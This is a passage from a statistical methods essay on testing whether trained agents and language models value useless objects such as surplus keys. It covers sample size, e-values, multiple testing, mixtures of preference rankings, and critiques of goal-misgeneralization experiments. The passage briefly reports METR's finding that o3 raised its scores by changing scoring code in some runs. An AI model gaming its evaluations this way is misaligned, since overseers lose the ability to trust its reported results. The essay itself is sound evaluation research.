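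*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. In one benchmark, mathematics problems generated from the same template differed only in details, and their outcomes had a correlation of about 0.74. The score for 100 problems had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points when they came from 10 templates, compared with 2.7 when each came from a different template. For programming tasks grouped by software project, the correlation was only 0.037.

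Repeating a few tasks many times can waste most of the repetitions. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) tested language models on 36 tasks with 13 repetitions of each. The original sample-size calculation covered the number of output pairs but not the number of tasks. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. At the upper end, the 468 pairs for a model gave only about as much information as 38 independent pairs.

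For an agent that always takes its top-scoring action, only new rooms add information. Miller advises against lowering a language model's sampling temperature to reduce noise, partly for this reason. In one of his examples, the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance between questions triples.

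The tester can estimate ρ in a pilot study before fixing the number of rooms. In Qiu's tests, pilot data predicted quite accurately how much the standard deviation would grow, although individual predictions for the mathematics problems were off by up to 16%. Qiu also cites simulations of medical trials in which pilots were usually too small to estimate the correlation precisely. A cautious tester would plan for a ρ somewhat above her estimate.

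Waiting until the main test to estimate this variation is risky when there are few groups. A common method, the cluster bootstrap, resamples whole groups to estimate how much the average varies. Qiu found that its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates, 53% with two software projects, and never with one project.

### One agent or a training method

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish claims about one trained model, which they call an "artifact", from claims about the procedure that produced it. They trained the language model BERT 25 times with different random seeds so that other researchers could test claims about the procedure.

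The tester needs to repeat the episode to support a claim about how one agent behaves in one room. A claim about how that agent behaves in a type of room requires testing it in more rooms of that type, and a claim about a training method requires more training runs, each tested in a variety of rooms. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) likewise treats training seeds as the units of replication, and notes that 200 evaluation questions are not equivalent to 200 independent seeds.

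The number of runs needed can vary widely. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a difference of two percentage points between two language-model agents takes 9 runs of each, based on a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found a standard deviation of about 5 points between training seeds in reinforcement learning for language models. With that much variation, detecting a two-point difference between training methods would take about 99 training runs of each. The tasks and models also differed, so the source of randomness isn't the only reason for the gap.

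Few researchers train that many agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues reported that 3 to 10 runs were typical. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on a set of Atari games and found that it took 50 to 100 runs to get reliable median scores. A few runs can also agree by luck. In *CRAX* (2026), the confidence interval for two tasks was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three happened to give similar results.

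For research with few training runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores. The interquartile mean is a poor choice for testing whether agents value keys, because it could discard the scores of the few that do.

A simpler method is to reduce each run to one number, such as the difference in log-odds between the key and the sham, and analyse those numbers. Reveron-Fonseca did something similar with an exact sign-flip test. If neither object has an advantage, and the differences are symmetric around zero, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The test compares the observed average with the averages under every possible combination of signs. Five runs have only 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 6%. A tester therefore needs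 at least six runs to reach the 5% level, however strongly every agent prefers the key, and with exactly six, all the differences must have the same sign.

In Reveron-Fonseca's grid world, detecting a true 10-point difference in success between the two kinds of network would take 11 pairs of runs, and detecting a 5-point difference would take 43. Testing each agent three times would only reduce the 43 pairs to 36. Classifying each run as having learned the task or not made the comparison far less efficient, since detecting a 10-point difference in the share of successful runs would take 93 pairs. New random seeds for the test episodes also changed the classification of 8 of the 30 agents with memory, even though their weights stayed the same. Estimating v for each training run is therefore better than labelling each agent as valuing keys or not.

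A tester might also find that no training run produces an agent that values keys. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives the Wilson interval for this case. If none of 50 runs shows a behaviour, up to 7.1% of new runs might still show it.

Someone testing a large language model usually has one model and can't afford to repeat its training. She can repeat cheaper later stages, such as fine-tuning, but this shows only how much the results of those stages vary. Her conclusions about the original training apply only to that model, and she can't say whether repeating it would have produced the same v.

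### Large samples and trivial biases

With a small network and a simple grid, the tester may have the opposite problem of running so many episodes that she detects differences too small to matter. Agarwal and colleagues warn that, with enough data, any trivial effect can become statistically significant.

Suppose the sham is slightly less bright than the key, which gives the key an advantage of 0.001, about a ninth of a step. With a τ of 0.1, the agent chooses the key over the sham 50.25% of the time. The tester has an 80% chance of detecting this with 314,000 choices. The test would correctly find that the agent favours the key, but it would not show whether the agent came to value the key because it was useful in training. No two objects match perfectly, so a large enough test will find a difference between almost any pair.

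The tester should therefore decide in advance the smallest v that would matter for her purpose (the smallest effect of interest). In a room with one key, she might choose one step (0.009). She might choose a much smaller v where the agent can collect the value repeatedly.

To show that v is smaller than this, she can use an equivalence test, which consists of two one-sided tests. The first tests the hypothesis that v is 0.009 or higher, and the second that it is −0.009 or lower. She can conclude that v lies between these limits if she rejects both hypotheses at the 5% level, which happens when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the limits. The table shows how she could interpret different results if the sham has removed all bias.

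| 90% interval for v | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|
| −0.004 to 0.004 | Any valuation is smaller than one step |
| 0.001 to 0.003 | The agent values the key, but at less than one step |
| 0.004 to 0.016 | The agent values the key, possibly at more than one step |
| 0.012 to 0.020 | The agent values the key at more than one step |
| −0.008 to 0.024 | The test is too small to tell |

The second row is both statistically significant and too small to matter. Patra and Jha (2026) stress in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* that a nonsignificant result doesn't show that an effect is negligible, and that evidence for a negligible effect isn't evidence that it is exactly zero. An equivalence test also needs a large sample. If v is zero and the key and the sham are in the same room, the test needs about 34(τ/0.009)² choices, or 4,200 when τ is 0.1, to have an 80% chance of showing that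 v is within one step.

Before the experiment, Reveron-Fonseca set a threshold of this kind, requiring a network with memory to beat a network of the same size that had access to the time by at least 15 percentage points. The actual difference was 3.3 points. Although this was statistically significant (corrected p = 0.041), Reveron-Fonseca counted the hypothesis as not supported. The rule was more lenient than the fourth row of the table, because it required only the average to reach 15 points and the interval to exclude zero.

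### What a Bayes factor adds

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. If the observed choices were ten times as probable under the valuation hypothesis as under the noise hypothesis, the Bayes factor is 10 in favour of valuation. Unlike a p-value, it can also support the noise hypothesis.

To calculate the Bayes factor, the tester has to state which values of v the valuation hypothesis predicts. Suppose she observes 50.25% pickups in the test with 314,000 choices, which gives a p-value of 0.005. If she assumes that v is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the Bayes factor is 2.8 in favour of no valuation, because most of the values she considered plausible would have produced a much larger preference. If she assumes a standard deviation of 0.002 instead, the same data favour a valuation by 7.9 to 1.

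In a very large sample, a p-value can count against a v of zero while the Bayes factor supports it, a result statisticians call Lindley's paradox. The two measure different things, and neither shows whether v exceeds one step. Patra and Jha point out that, under fairly general assumptions, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of at most about 2.5 against zero, so a barely significant result is weak evidence by this standard.

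For the key test, a confidence interval is probably more useful than a Bayes factor, because the tester can compare it with any smallest effect of interest. If she does report a Bayes factor, she should fix the predicted range of v in advance and show how the result changes with other reasonable ranges. The calibration agents trained with small known rewards could help her choose the predicted range.

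### Stopping when the result looks good

A tester who checks the results after every few hundred choices and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05 is more likely to get a false positive, because each check is another chance for noise to push the p-value below that threshold. Patra and Jha simulated studies with no real effect in which the researcher checked the results 100 times. Without an adjustment for repeated checks, 37.6% of the studies produced a false positive.

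She can avoid this by fixing the number of choices in advance, or by using a method that allows repeated checks. One such method starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every choice. If she wants to detect a pickup rate of 52.5%, she multiplies the score by 0.525/0.5, or 1.05, when the agent takes the key, and by 0.475/0.5, or 0.95, when it takes the sham. If the agent has no preference, the score stays the same on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore stop and report a preference if the score reaches 20.

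This is an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that the procedure is equivalent to Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test with no lower limit for accepting the null hypothesis. In Patra and Jha's simulation, an e-value procedure produced false positives in only 2.2% of studies.

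If the true rate is 52.5%, the score takes about 2,400 choices on average to reach 20. That is fewer than the 3,100 in the fixed plan, but some tests will take much longer. The tester also has to guess the size of the effect. If v is only half as large as she assumed, the guarantee against false positives still holds, but the logarithm of the score doesn't grow on average, and the test may run for a very long time. If the agent has no preference, the score will probably never reach 20, so she needs to set a maximum number of choices. If she reaches that maximum, she stops and reports an interval that remains valid under repeated checks.

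The observations also have to be independent. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) deals with surveys in which each person makes several choices, and it updates the evidence once per person. A tester making a claim about a training method should likewise update the evidence once per training run rather than after every episode.

According to Patra and Jha, Bayes factors are immune to this problem only under specific conditions on the hypotheses and the prior, though some researchers believe they are immune in general. The score above meets those conditions because it compares two fixed pickup rates, so it is a Bayes factor as well as an e-value.

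### Testing many objects

If the tester checks 20 objects that the agent doesn't value, each at the 5% level, she has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Trying several prompts, checkpoints or ways of counting pickups also raises the chance of a false positive, even if she reports only the most striking result.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 20 objects is then tested at the 0.25% level, and keeping the power at 80% takes about 1.9 times as many choices per object as without the correction. Holm's method is slightly less strict but gives the same guarantee. It tests the smallest p-value at the 0.25% level, the next at 5%/19, and so on until a p-value misses its level. *Probe with Participation Trophies* applies Holm's method within seven groups of tests, the largest containing 150.

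These methods limit the chance of even one false positive. A tester looking for candidates to study further may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the objects she reports. Software libraries such as *evalci* (2026), which is for language-model evaluations, now make corrections for multiple tests easy, and *evalci* also includes power calculations and clustered standard errors.

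A correction doesn't fix the estimate itself. Suppose the tester compares each of the 20 objects with its own sham in 3,100 choices, and τ is 0.1. Even if all the true values are zero, the largest estimate will average 0.0067, about three quarters of a step. So she should estimate v again with new data for the object with the largest estimate. Reveron-Fonseca held back 64 maps until the analysis plan was final, and used them only once, for the main comparison.

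Testing many shams can also make the key's result easier to interpret. Suppose the tester has 19 shams that were as familiar in training as the key but never useful, and measures how strongly the agent favours each of the 20 objects over an empty route. If the key's usefulness made no difference and nothing else set it apart, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first. This comparison allows for small biases between any two objects, because those biases are part of the spread among the shams. More episodes with the same 20 objects would measure their ranking more precisely, but would not reduce the 1 in 20 probability that the key ranks first by chance.

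## Is a small average one weak preference or a rare strong one?

More trials make an average more precise, but very different agents can have the same average. Suppose an agent takes a useless key in 4% of trials. It might have a 4% chance of taking the key in every task, or it might take the key every time in 4% of the tasks and never in the others.

A tester can't tell these agents apart by trying each task once. If she picks tasks at random, each trial has a 4% chance of a key pickup with either agent. But when she repeats a task in which she has seen a pickup, the uniform agent takes the key again 4% of the time, while the selective agent takes it every time.

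### Repeating each task

Let p be the probability of a pickup in a given task, and K the number of times the tester repeats each task. The variance of the number of pickups per task is

K × average of p(1 − p) + K² × variance of p.

With 100 tasks and 50 repetitions, the uniform agent's variance comes entirely from the first term, which is 50 × 0.04 × 0.96, or about 2. For the selective agent, the first term is zero and the second is 2,500 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 96. The uniform agent's observed variance would rarely exceed 2.6 by chance, so the test easily separates the two.

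*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of benchmark scores in the same way, into variance between repeated answers to one question and variance between questions. Miller recommends repeated answers to make a score more precise, and here they also show where the pickups come from.

Real agents can fall between the two extremes. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that raised their scores by exploiting loopholes, such as by changing the scoring code. On one set of tasks, OpenAI's o3 did this in 8 of 1,087 runs, or 0.7%. In METR's table, all eight runs came from two tasks, with 6 of 18 runs in one and 2 of 6 in the other. If the rate had been 0.7% on every task, we would expect about 0.2 cases in those 24 runs. Unlike a useless key, a loophole helps the agent raise its score, but key pickups could cluster in the same way.

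The detours need to be the same length in every task, or noise alone can produce a large variance. Suppose an agent with no interest in keys has a noise scale τ of 0.02. It makes a two-step detour 29% of the time and an eight-step detour 2.7% of the time. If half the rooms have each kind of detour, the number of detours it makes in 50 repetitions has a variance across rooms of about 49, compared with 6.6 for an agent with the same average rate in every room.

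The test also fails if the agent always takes its top-scoring action. Every task then gives either 0 or 50 pickups, so a 4% average always comes with a variance of 96, even if the agent has the same small v everywhere and a slightly different bias in each room. Lowering a language model's temperature has a milder effect of the same kind. Wang compared pairs of models on a benchmark of code understanding and found that most of the variance came from repeated answers at a temperature of 0.8, but from differences between questions at 0.2. The total variance stayed about the same.

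Some models are also more consistent than others. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini gave nearly the same answer to every rephrasing of a question, while Llama 3.1's answers were closer to an even split. Clustered pickups may therefore mean only that the agent's choices have little noise. If the tester can read the action probabilities, she should compare both the log-odds and the pickup counts across rooms.

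### Prompts, reasoning and training runs

A small average can also come from a language model that takes the key under one wording of the instructions in 25 and never under the others. Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates variance between items, between prompts and between repeated runs. The tester can separate them here by trying every wording in every room several times. The wordings must describe the same task and ask for the same form of answer, or they may measure different things.

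Repeating a task can't reveal a preference that depends on the model's reasoning. Suppose 4% of a model's chains of thought produce a strong preference for the key, whatever the room. Each repetition starts a new chain, so every room has a 4% pickup rate and the variance is about 2, as for the uniform agent. The tester can instead save the opening of each chain and have the model finish it many times. If the preference depends on the opening, a few openings will lead to a pickup nearly every time.

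She can also put ten keys in one episode. With an independent 4% chance for each key, the model takes at least one in 34% of episodes but almost never takes many. If 4% of chains produce a strong preference, the model takes all ten in 4% of episodes and none in the rest. However, the model's earlier actions are part of its input, so taking one key may make the next pickup more likely.

An average over training runs can hide a few unusual agents, just as Palfrey and Prisbrey's average could have hidden a few altruists. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) treats each fine-tuning run as a random draw from all the models the procedure could produce. If one run in 25 produces an agent that always takes keys and the rest produce agents that never do, the average is 4%, although no agent takes keys 4% of the time. A tester with 20 runs has a 44% chance of seeing no agent that takes keys, however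 many tasks she gives each agent.

### When one noisy ranking is not enough

With three or more objects, the tester can check whether a single ranking plus noise explains all the choices. Under strong stochastic transitivity, if an agent chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it must choose A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. For example, an agent that chooses a key over a coin 60% of the time, and the coin over a lever 60% of the time, must choose the key over the lever at least 60% of the time.

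The condition holds if every comparison has the same noise, because the value gap between the key and the lever is the sum of the two smaller gaps. Cattelan's *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes that the basic Thurstone model satisfies it. The Bradley–Terry model, which is the logit rule applied to pairs, also satisfies it and predicts a 69% chance of choosing the key over the lever.

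A mixture of rankings can violate the condition even if each ranking is consistent. Suppose the agent uses one of three rankings at random: key, coin, lever; coin, lever, key; or lever, key, coin. It then chooses the key over the coin, the coin over the lever, and the lever over the key, each two thirds of the time.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for such mixtures in seven open-weight models of 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: choosing the funnier joke, the person a driverless car should sacrifice (from the Moral Machine experiment), the more populous US city, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model received every pair in both orders and under four prompts, several times each.

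The researchers ranked the items in each set of three by how often the model chose them overall. They then calculated how far the rate at which it chose the top item over the bottom one fell short of the condition. They compared the average shortfall with those from 1,000 simulated datasets in which the chance of winning depended only on the gap in overall choice rates. The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every case. GPT-OSS 20B's choices even formed a cycle. It would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

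The researchers repeated the test within each combination of prompt and order, and the excess remained significant in all 27 model-task pairs they list. The median excess ranged from 0.02 to 9 percentage points. Mixing prompts or orders therefore does not explain the result.

Chawla and colleagues' control for labels is weaker. They used random letters to stand for the items, but the published algorithm draws the letters once per pair and reuses them. Within a fixed prompt and order, a bias toward certain letters would push choices on each pair in a constant direction, which could itself produce violations. They did not test this separately.

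### Fitting several rankings

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. On each trial, the model uses ranking k with probability π(k). It chooses at random with probability α(k), and otherwise follows the logit rule with that ranking's scores θ(k). The probability of choosing item i over item j is

Σ π(k) × [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ(k) − θⱼ(k))))].

The random-choice term works like a lapse rate. The rest resembles what economists call mixed logit. *Logic-Logit* (2026) explains that in mixed logit, the chooser's tastes come from a distribution.

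The table shows the effective number of rankings, which is 1 when one ranking has all the weight. Asterisks mark fits that the researchers flagged as unreliable.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
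| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

One ranking was enough in eight of the 28 cases, including three of the four tasks for Gemma 4. People's answers to the Moral Machine needed several rankings. The largest, with a weight of 59%, favored protecting children and pregnant women. Another, with a weight of 26%, favored protecting high-status people such as doctors and executives, a minority preference that an average would have hidden.

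To test the method, the researchers simulated choices from known mixtures. The fit recovered the rankings well, except when there were many similar rankings or when random choices dominated. They also hid some pairs of items and predicted the choices between them. The mixture usually did at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. These gains are the best evidence for real structure, because the letters were drawn at random for each pair and a bias towards some letters couldn't help predict the hidden choices.

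The number of rankings is less certain. On jokes and city populations, the mixture predicted little or no better than one ranking, although the table lists several rankings for most models. OLMo's choices about half-lives had one of the largest violations of transitivity, yet the fit found only one ranking, so something other than a mixture must have caused the violation. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons. Cattelan describes another possibility, that different aspects of the objects decide different comparisons.

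### One utility for each model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reached a more favourable view of coherence. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked most questions ten times at a temperature of 1, and averaged over both orders of the options. They then fitted a Thurstone model, which gives each outcome an average utility and its own amount of noise. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, and the probability of a preference cycle fell below 1% in the largest.

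Chawla and colleagues' test doesn't rule out this model, because the noise differs between outcomes. Suppose the average utilities are 0.03 for a key, 0.02 for a coin and zero for a lever, with noise of 0.01 for the key and the coin and 0.05 for the lever. The agent chooses the key over the coin 76% of the time, but over the lever only 72% of the time. That violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the agent has only one ranking. However, this model can't produce a true cycle like GPT-OSS's.

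The two papers also used different kinds of items. Most people would find it easy to choose between a kayak and an asteroid impact, and easy choices produce few cycles. Mazeika and colleagues scored their utilities on predicting the more frequent choice, which hides a minority preference.

Researchers disagree about whether coherence rises with scale. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, rewrote some of the same outcomes in seven versions, from worst to best, and compared each version with 30 other statements. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. The share of comparisons that met this standard ranged from 10% for a model without chat training to 80% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Without reasoning, the share was 25% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54% for Mini and 41% for the full model. Reasoning raised all three shares, but Mini's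 was still the highest.

This standard is strict because one small dip makes the whole comparison fail. Most of the curves rose overall. Ajayi and colleagues also argue that the models' near-certain answers show firm commitments rather than noise. But they set the temperature to zero, which makes repeated answers nearly identical even if the model is close to indifferent.

### What these results imply for a key

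Rejecting the model of a single noisy ranking doesn't show that an agent values a useless object. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, report that violations of this kind of model are common. An agent might have two rankings that disagree about coins and levers but both give keys no value. Another agent might have one consistent ranking in which a useless key has a positive v.

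When a model produces several different rankings, the differences may not reflect its values at all. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which suggests confusion about a fact. Similarly, a language model could always fetch the key in the few chains of thought where it wrongly concludes that there is a door. The tester should check what the model believes in those chains, since its average answer about doors may be correct.

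A coherent overall ranking is equally weak evidence about any one outcome. In a set of 500 outcomes, each appears in only 0.6% of the possible triples. Even if every triple containing a given outcome were cyclic, the overall rate of cycles could still be below 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models value some states as means to an end. They found that as models get larger, their utilities for intermediate states, such as working hard, more closely match the value of the outcomes those states lead to. This is consistent with an agent valuing a key because it opens a door, but it doesn't show how much the agent would value the key if there were no door.

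### Higher prices

Lengthening the detour separates a weak preference from a rare strong one. Suppose τ is 0.01, the uniform agent values the key at 0.04 in every task, and the selective agent values it at 0.5 in 4% of tasks and at zero in the rest. With an eight-step detour, both take the key in about 4% of trials.

| Detour | Price | Uniform agent | Selective agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.018 | 90% | 18% |
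| 4 steps | 0.036 | 60% | 7% |
| 8 steps | 0.072 | 4% | 4% |
| 16 steps | 0.144 | 0.003% | 4% |
| 40 steps | 0.360 | almost never | 4% |

Lapses and habits can also keep the pickup rate at 4% as the reward given up for each pickup rises, but the selective agent's pickups come from the same few tasks each time, and they stop when the reward given up exceeds 0.5.

The tester should therefore find the tasks where the pickups occur, confirm them with new trials, and measure a separate choice curve there. If she pools all the tasks instead, the selective agent's indifference point is about 0.001, or a tenth of a step, even though in one task out of 25 that agent would give up almost half the reward to reach the square.

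## What do existing experiments on trained agents show?

In three sets of published experiments, trained agents collected keys they could not use. Two sets tested small networks trained by reinforcement learning, and the third tested a language model. None included a sham object or varied the length of the detour to trace a choice curve, so their results fit several explanations that those controls would distinguish.

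### Scarce keys in training, plentiful keys in the test

The oldest of the three experiments is the one in which Langosco and colleagues' agents collected surplus keys. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) first described it in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of Langosco and colleagues' paper. An agent moves through a maze with keys and chests. It picks up a key by walking over it, and opening a chest uses up one key. Only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key it found. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

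The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Koch and colleagues describe it as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They give no pickup counts, and they mention several random seeds without saying how many agents they trained on this task. Their evidence is this description, some videos, and a graph in which the return on the test levels stays far below the return in training. An agent that got lost in the maze could also have a low return.

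The detours may also have reduced the agent's discounted return very little. With the discount factor of 0.999 per step that Koch and colleagues used, taking ten extra steps to collect a surplus key before opening the last chest lowers the value of that chest by 1%, and taking fifty lowers it by 5%. A v of about a hundredth of a chest would be enough to explain many of these detours, but so would a small error in the agent's learned values.

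A habit of moving towards anything that looks like a key explains one of their observations better than a small value placed on having keys. The top right corner of the game's screen shows the keys the agent already has, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them, leaving chests unopened.

The training method, PPO, also trains a critic, which estimates how much reward the agent will collect from its current state. A tester could try to read v from the network by comparing the critic's estimates with and without a surplus key in hand, but a higher estimate with the key would not be enough to show that the agent would give up anything for it. In the final version of the paper, Koch and colleagues found that an agent's behaviour can contradict its critic. In their coin game, the critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall at the end of the level,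 where the coin had always been in training. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going in all 114 cases.

### Adding surplus keys to the training levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* repeats the task with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in test levels. An agent can open at most 3 chests in either type of level. The researchers varied the share of training levels with surplus keys from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and measured the average return on 256 test levels.

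Standard training stopped the over-collection only at a share of about 10% or more. Below that, agents still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the test levels under the proxy goal, which rewards keys, so they had not simply become incompetent. In Langosco and colleagues' coin game, a share of 2% was enough to correct the agents.

The researchers also tried training methods in which an adversary selects levels with high regret, where the agent's return falls far short of the best possible. The most flexible version of the adversary prevented the problem at every share above zero they tested when it was given the exact best possible return, but it did worse than standard training when it had to estimate that return from the agent's past results. Agents rarely got a high return by chance on levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated the best possible return on those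 levels.

These results are good evidence that the surplus pickups come from training. The network and the appearance of the keys stayed the same while the share of surplus-key levels changed, so a built-in attraction to the look of a key can't be the whole explanation. But the return falls whether the agent values keys or merely has a habit of walking to them, so we can't use the drop in return to distinguish the two.

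The study's theorems suggest that a small valuation would be much harder to train away than the gross over-collection in these experiments. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If at most a share ε of levels have surplus keys, a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere can meet this standard, because it loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others. An agent that only makes two-step detours loses far less, at 0.018 per detour. If 10% of levels have surplus keys and the agent makes one detour in each, its average loss is 0.0018.

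The theorem about the regret-based method has a similar gap. It guarantees that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret loses at most ε on average in the test. If ε is 0.02, an agent that gives up 0.018 for a useless key on every level satisfies the guarantee. A developer could therefore use this method successfully and still get an agent with a small positive v.

### A language model and a useless key

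Arghal and colleagues came closest to the test with the useless key. Their agent, OpenAI's open-weight language model GPT-OSS-20B, reasoned briefly at each step and chose one of four moves. They used a temperature of 0.7 and the model's low reasoning setting, because otherwise it often failed to finish reasoning on large, crowded grids.

The model had 30 steps to reach the goal. It picked up the useless key in 17.0% of runs in the room without a door and in 67.3% of runs in the grid with two equally short paths.

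These percentages don't fit the stated number of runs. Arghal and colleagues report a success rate of 98.9% over 100 runs in the room without a door, but 100 runs can only give a whole-number percentage. If the success and pickup rates come from the same set of runs, that set contained either 88 runs with 15 pickups or 94 runs with 16. The figures for the two-path grid fit 49 or 98 pairs of runs, not the stated 100. Perhaps some runs were left out because they ended in invalid answers. If 12 runs are missing from the room without a door, the pickup rate over all 100 could be from 15% to 27%.

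| Grid | Pickups that fit the reported rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| No door | 15 of 88, or 16 of 94 | 11% to 26% |
| Two paths | 66 of 98 | 58% to 76% |
| Two paths | 33 of 49 | 53% to 79% |

The intervals assume that runs are independent. If the runs without a door came from ten layouts, and layout explained 37% of the variance, as it did in Reveron-Fonseca's grid world, the first interval would widen to roughly 7% to 37%.

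### Could errors explain the 17%?

In the room without a door, an average of 2.8% of the model's moves in each run were wrong, meaning they were not on a shortest route to the goal. The average was 2.7% on ordinary seven-by-seven grids with no key. The grids are not matched, but the useless key doesn't seem to have made the model much more error-prone overall. Arghal and colleagues write that the model did slightly worse in the room without a door than in the room with one, where 1.3% of moves were wrong, but that difference is only about 1.2 standard errors.

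Evenly spread errors would rarely lead the model to pick up a key that lay off its route. If the route passed one step from the key and the model moved in each of the three wrong directions equally often, it would step onto the key by mistake in about 0.9% of runs. Reaching a key two steps away would take two mistakes in a row. The prompt showed the model only the current grid and whether it was carrying the key, so it couldn't continue a mistaken plan from an earlier step.

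A rate of 17% is far above this, but errors may not be evenly spread. The model might misread the grid at one cell and go the wrong way there in a sixth of its runs, whether or not a key lies that way. The key could also lie on one of several equally short routes, and the model could then collect it without error. To rule out both possibilities, the tester needs to run the model in the same room without the key. Arghal and colleagues ran a keyless control for the two-path grid, but not for this one.

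The low error rate also limits how long the detours can have been. Half the steps in a detour are wrong moves, because the model's moves are correct again once it takes a shortest route to the goal. If all the wrong moves happened in the 17% of runs with a pickup, they made up about 16% of the moves in those runs. If the detours were all the same length, they could have been four steps long on a ten-step route, but not six, and about eight steps long on a twenty-step route. So the 17% seems to reflect a willingness to make short detours, and we can't infer from it what the model would do if the key were far away.

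### Wrong moves towards the key

In this room, 75% of the model's wrong moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues infer from this that the key distracts the model even when the model doesn't collect it. The percentage alone doesn't support this, because it includes the runs in which the model did collect the key. If 16 pickups took two wrong moves each, they would account for 32 moves towards the key. With 11 other wrong moves, none of them towards the key, the share would be 74%.

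The share of wrong moves that would go towards the key by chance depends on the layout. Suppose the goal is up and to the right in an open room, so the wrong moves are down and left. If the key is down and to the left, every wrong move goes towards it. If the key is down and to the right, half do, and if it is up and to the right, none do. The 75% could therefore be above or below the chance rate.

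Arghal and colleagues also don't report the number of wrong moves. If each run took ten moves, there would be about 25 wrong ones, giving an interval from roughly 55% to 88% even if every move were independent. A single run could also have a large effect. The success rate implies that one run failed, and they mention that the model sometimes got stuck moving back and forth between cells on the ordinary grids. If it did so for 30 steps in the failed run, it made 15 wrong moves, all in the same direction.

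A better statistic would use only the runs without a pickup and count each run once. It would compare the model's first wrong move with its first wrong move in the same room without a key.

### Two equally short paths

The result for the two-path grid looks stronger. If the model would otherwise have picked up the key half the time, chance would produce 66 pickups in 98 runs less than once in 1,000 tests, and would produce 33 in 49 about once in 50.

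However, half is not a safe baseline. About a quarter of the model's moves in this grid were wrong, and it failed to reach the goal in 29% of runs. A model that wanders so much can enter both paths in one run. If an indifferent model did this in a third of its runs and chose one path at random in the rest, it would collect the key in 67% of runs, almost exactly the observed rate. (Runs that failed before reaching the key would lower the baseline instead.)

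The share of keyless runs that crossed the key's cell is still missing. For the key to make a statistically significant difference, that share would have to be at most 53% with 98 runs of each kind, or at most 47% with 49 of each.

They do compare the paths by how much they overlap. For each pair of runs, one with the key and one without, they divided the number of states both visited by the number that either visited. The average was 65.6%, with a spread of 35.8 points, and they attribute the low overlap to the key. But two runs on the same grid can also take different paths. Suppose the model picks each of two paths half the time, runs on the same path overlap completely, and runs on different paths overlap by 30%. Two keyless runs would then have an average overlap of 65%, with a standard deviation of 35 points. The comparison needs pairs of keyless runs to show how much overlap to expect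 without a key.

The paper also concludes that the key lowered the success rate, from 75.5% to 71.4%. With 98 runs of each kind, this is a difference of four runs, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time.

### A rough estimate of the model's indifference price

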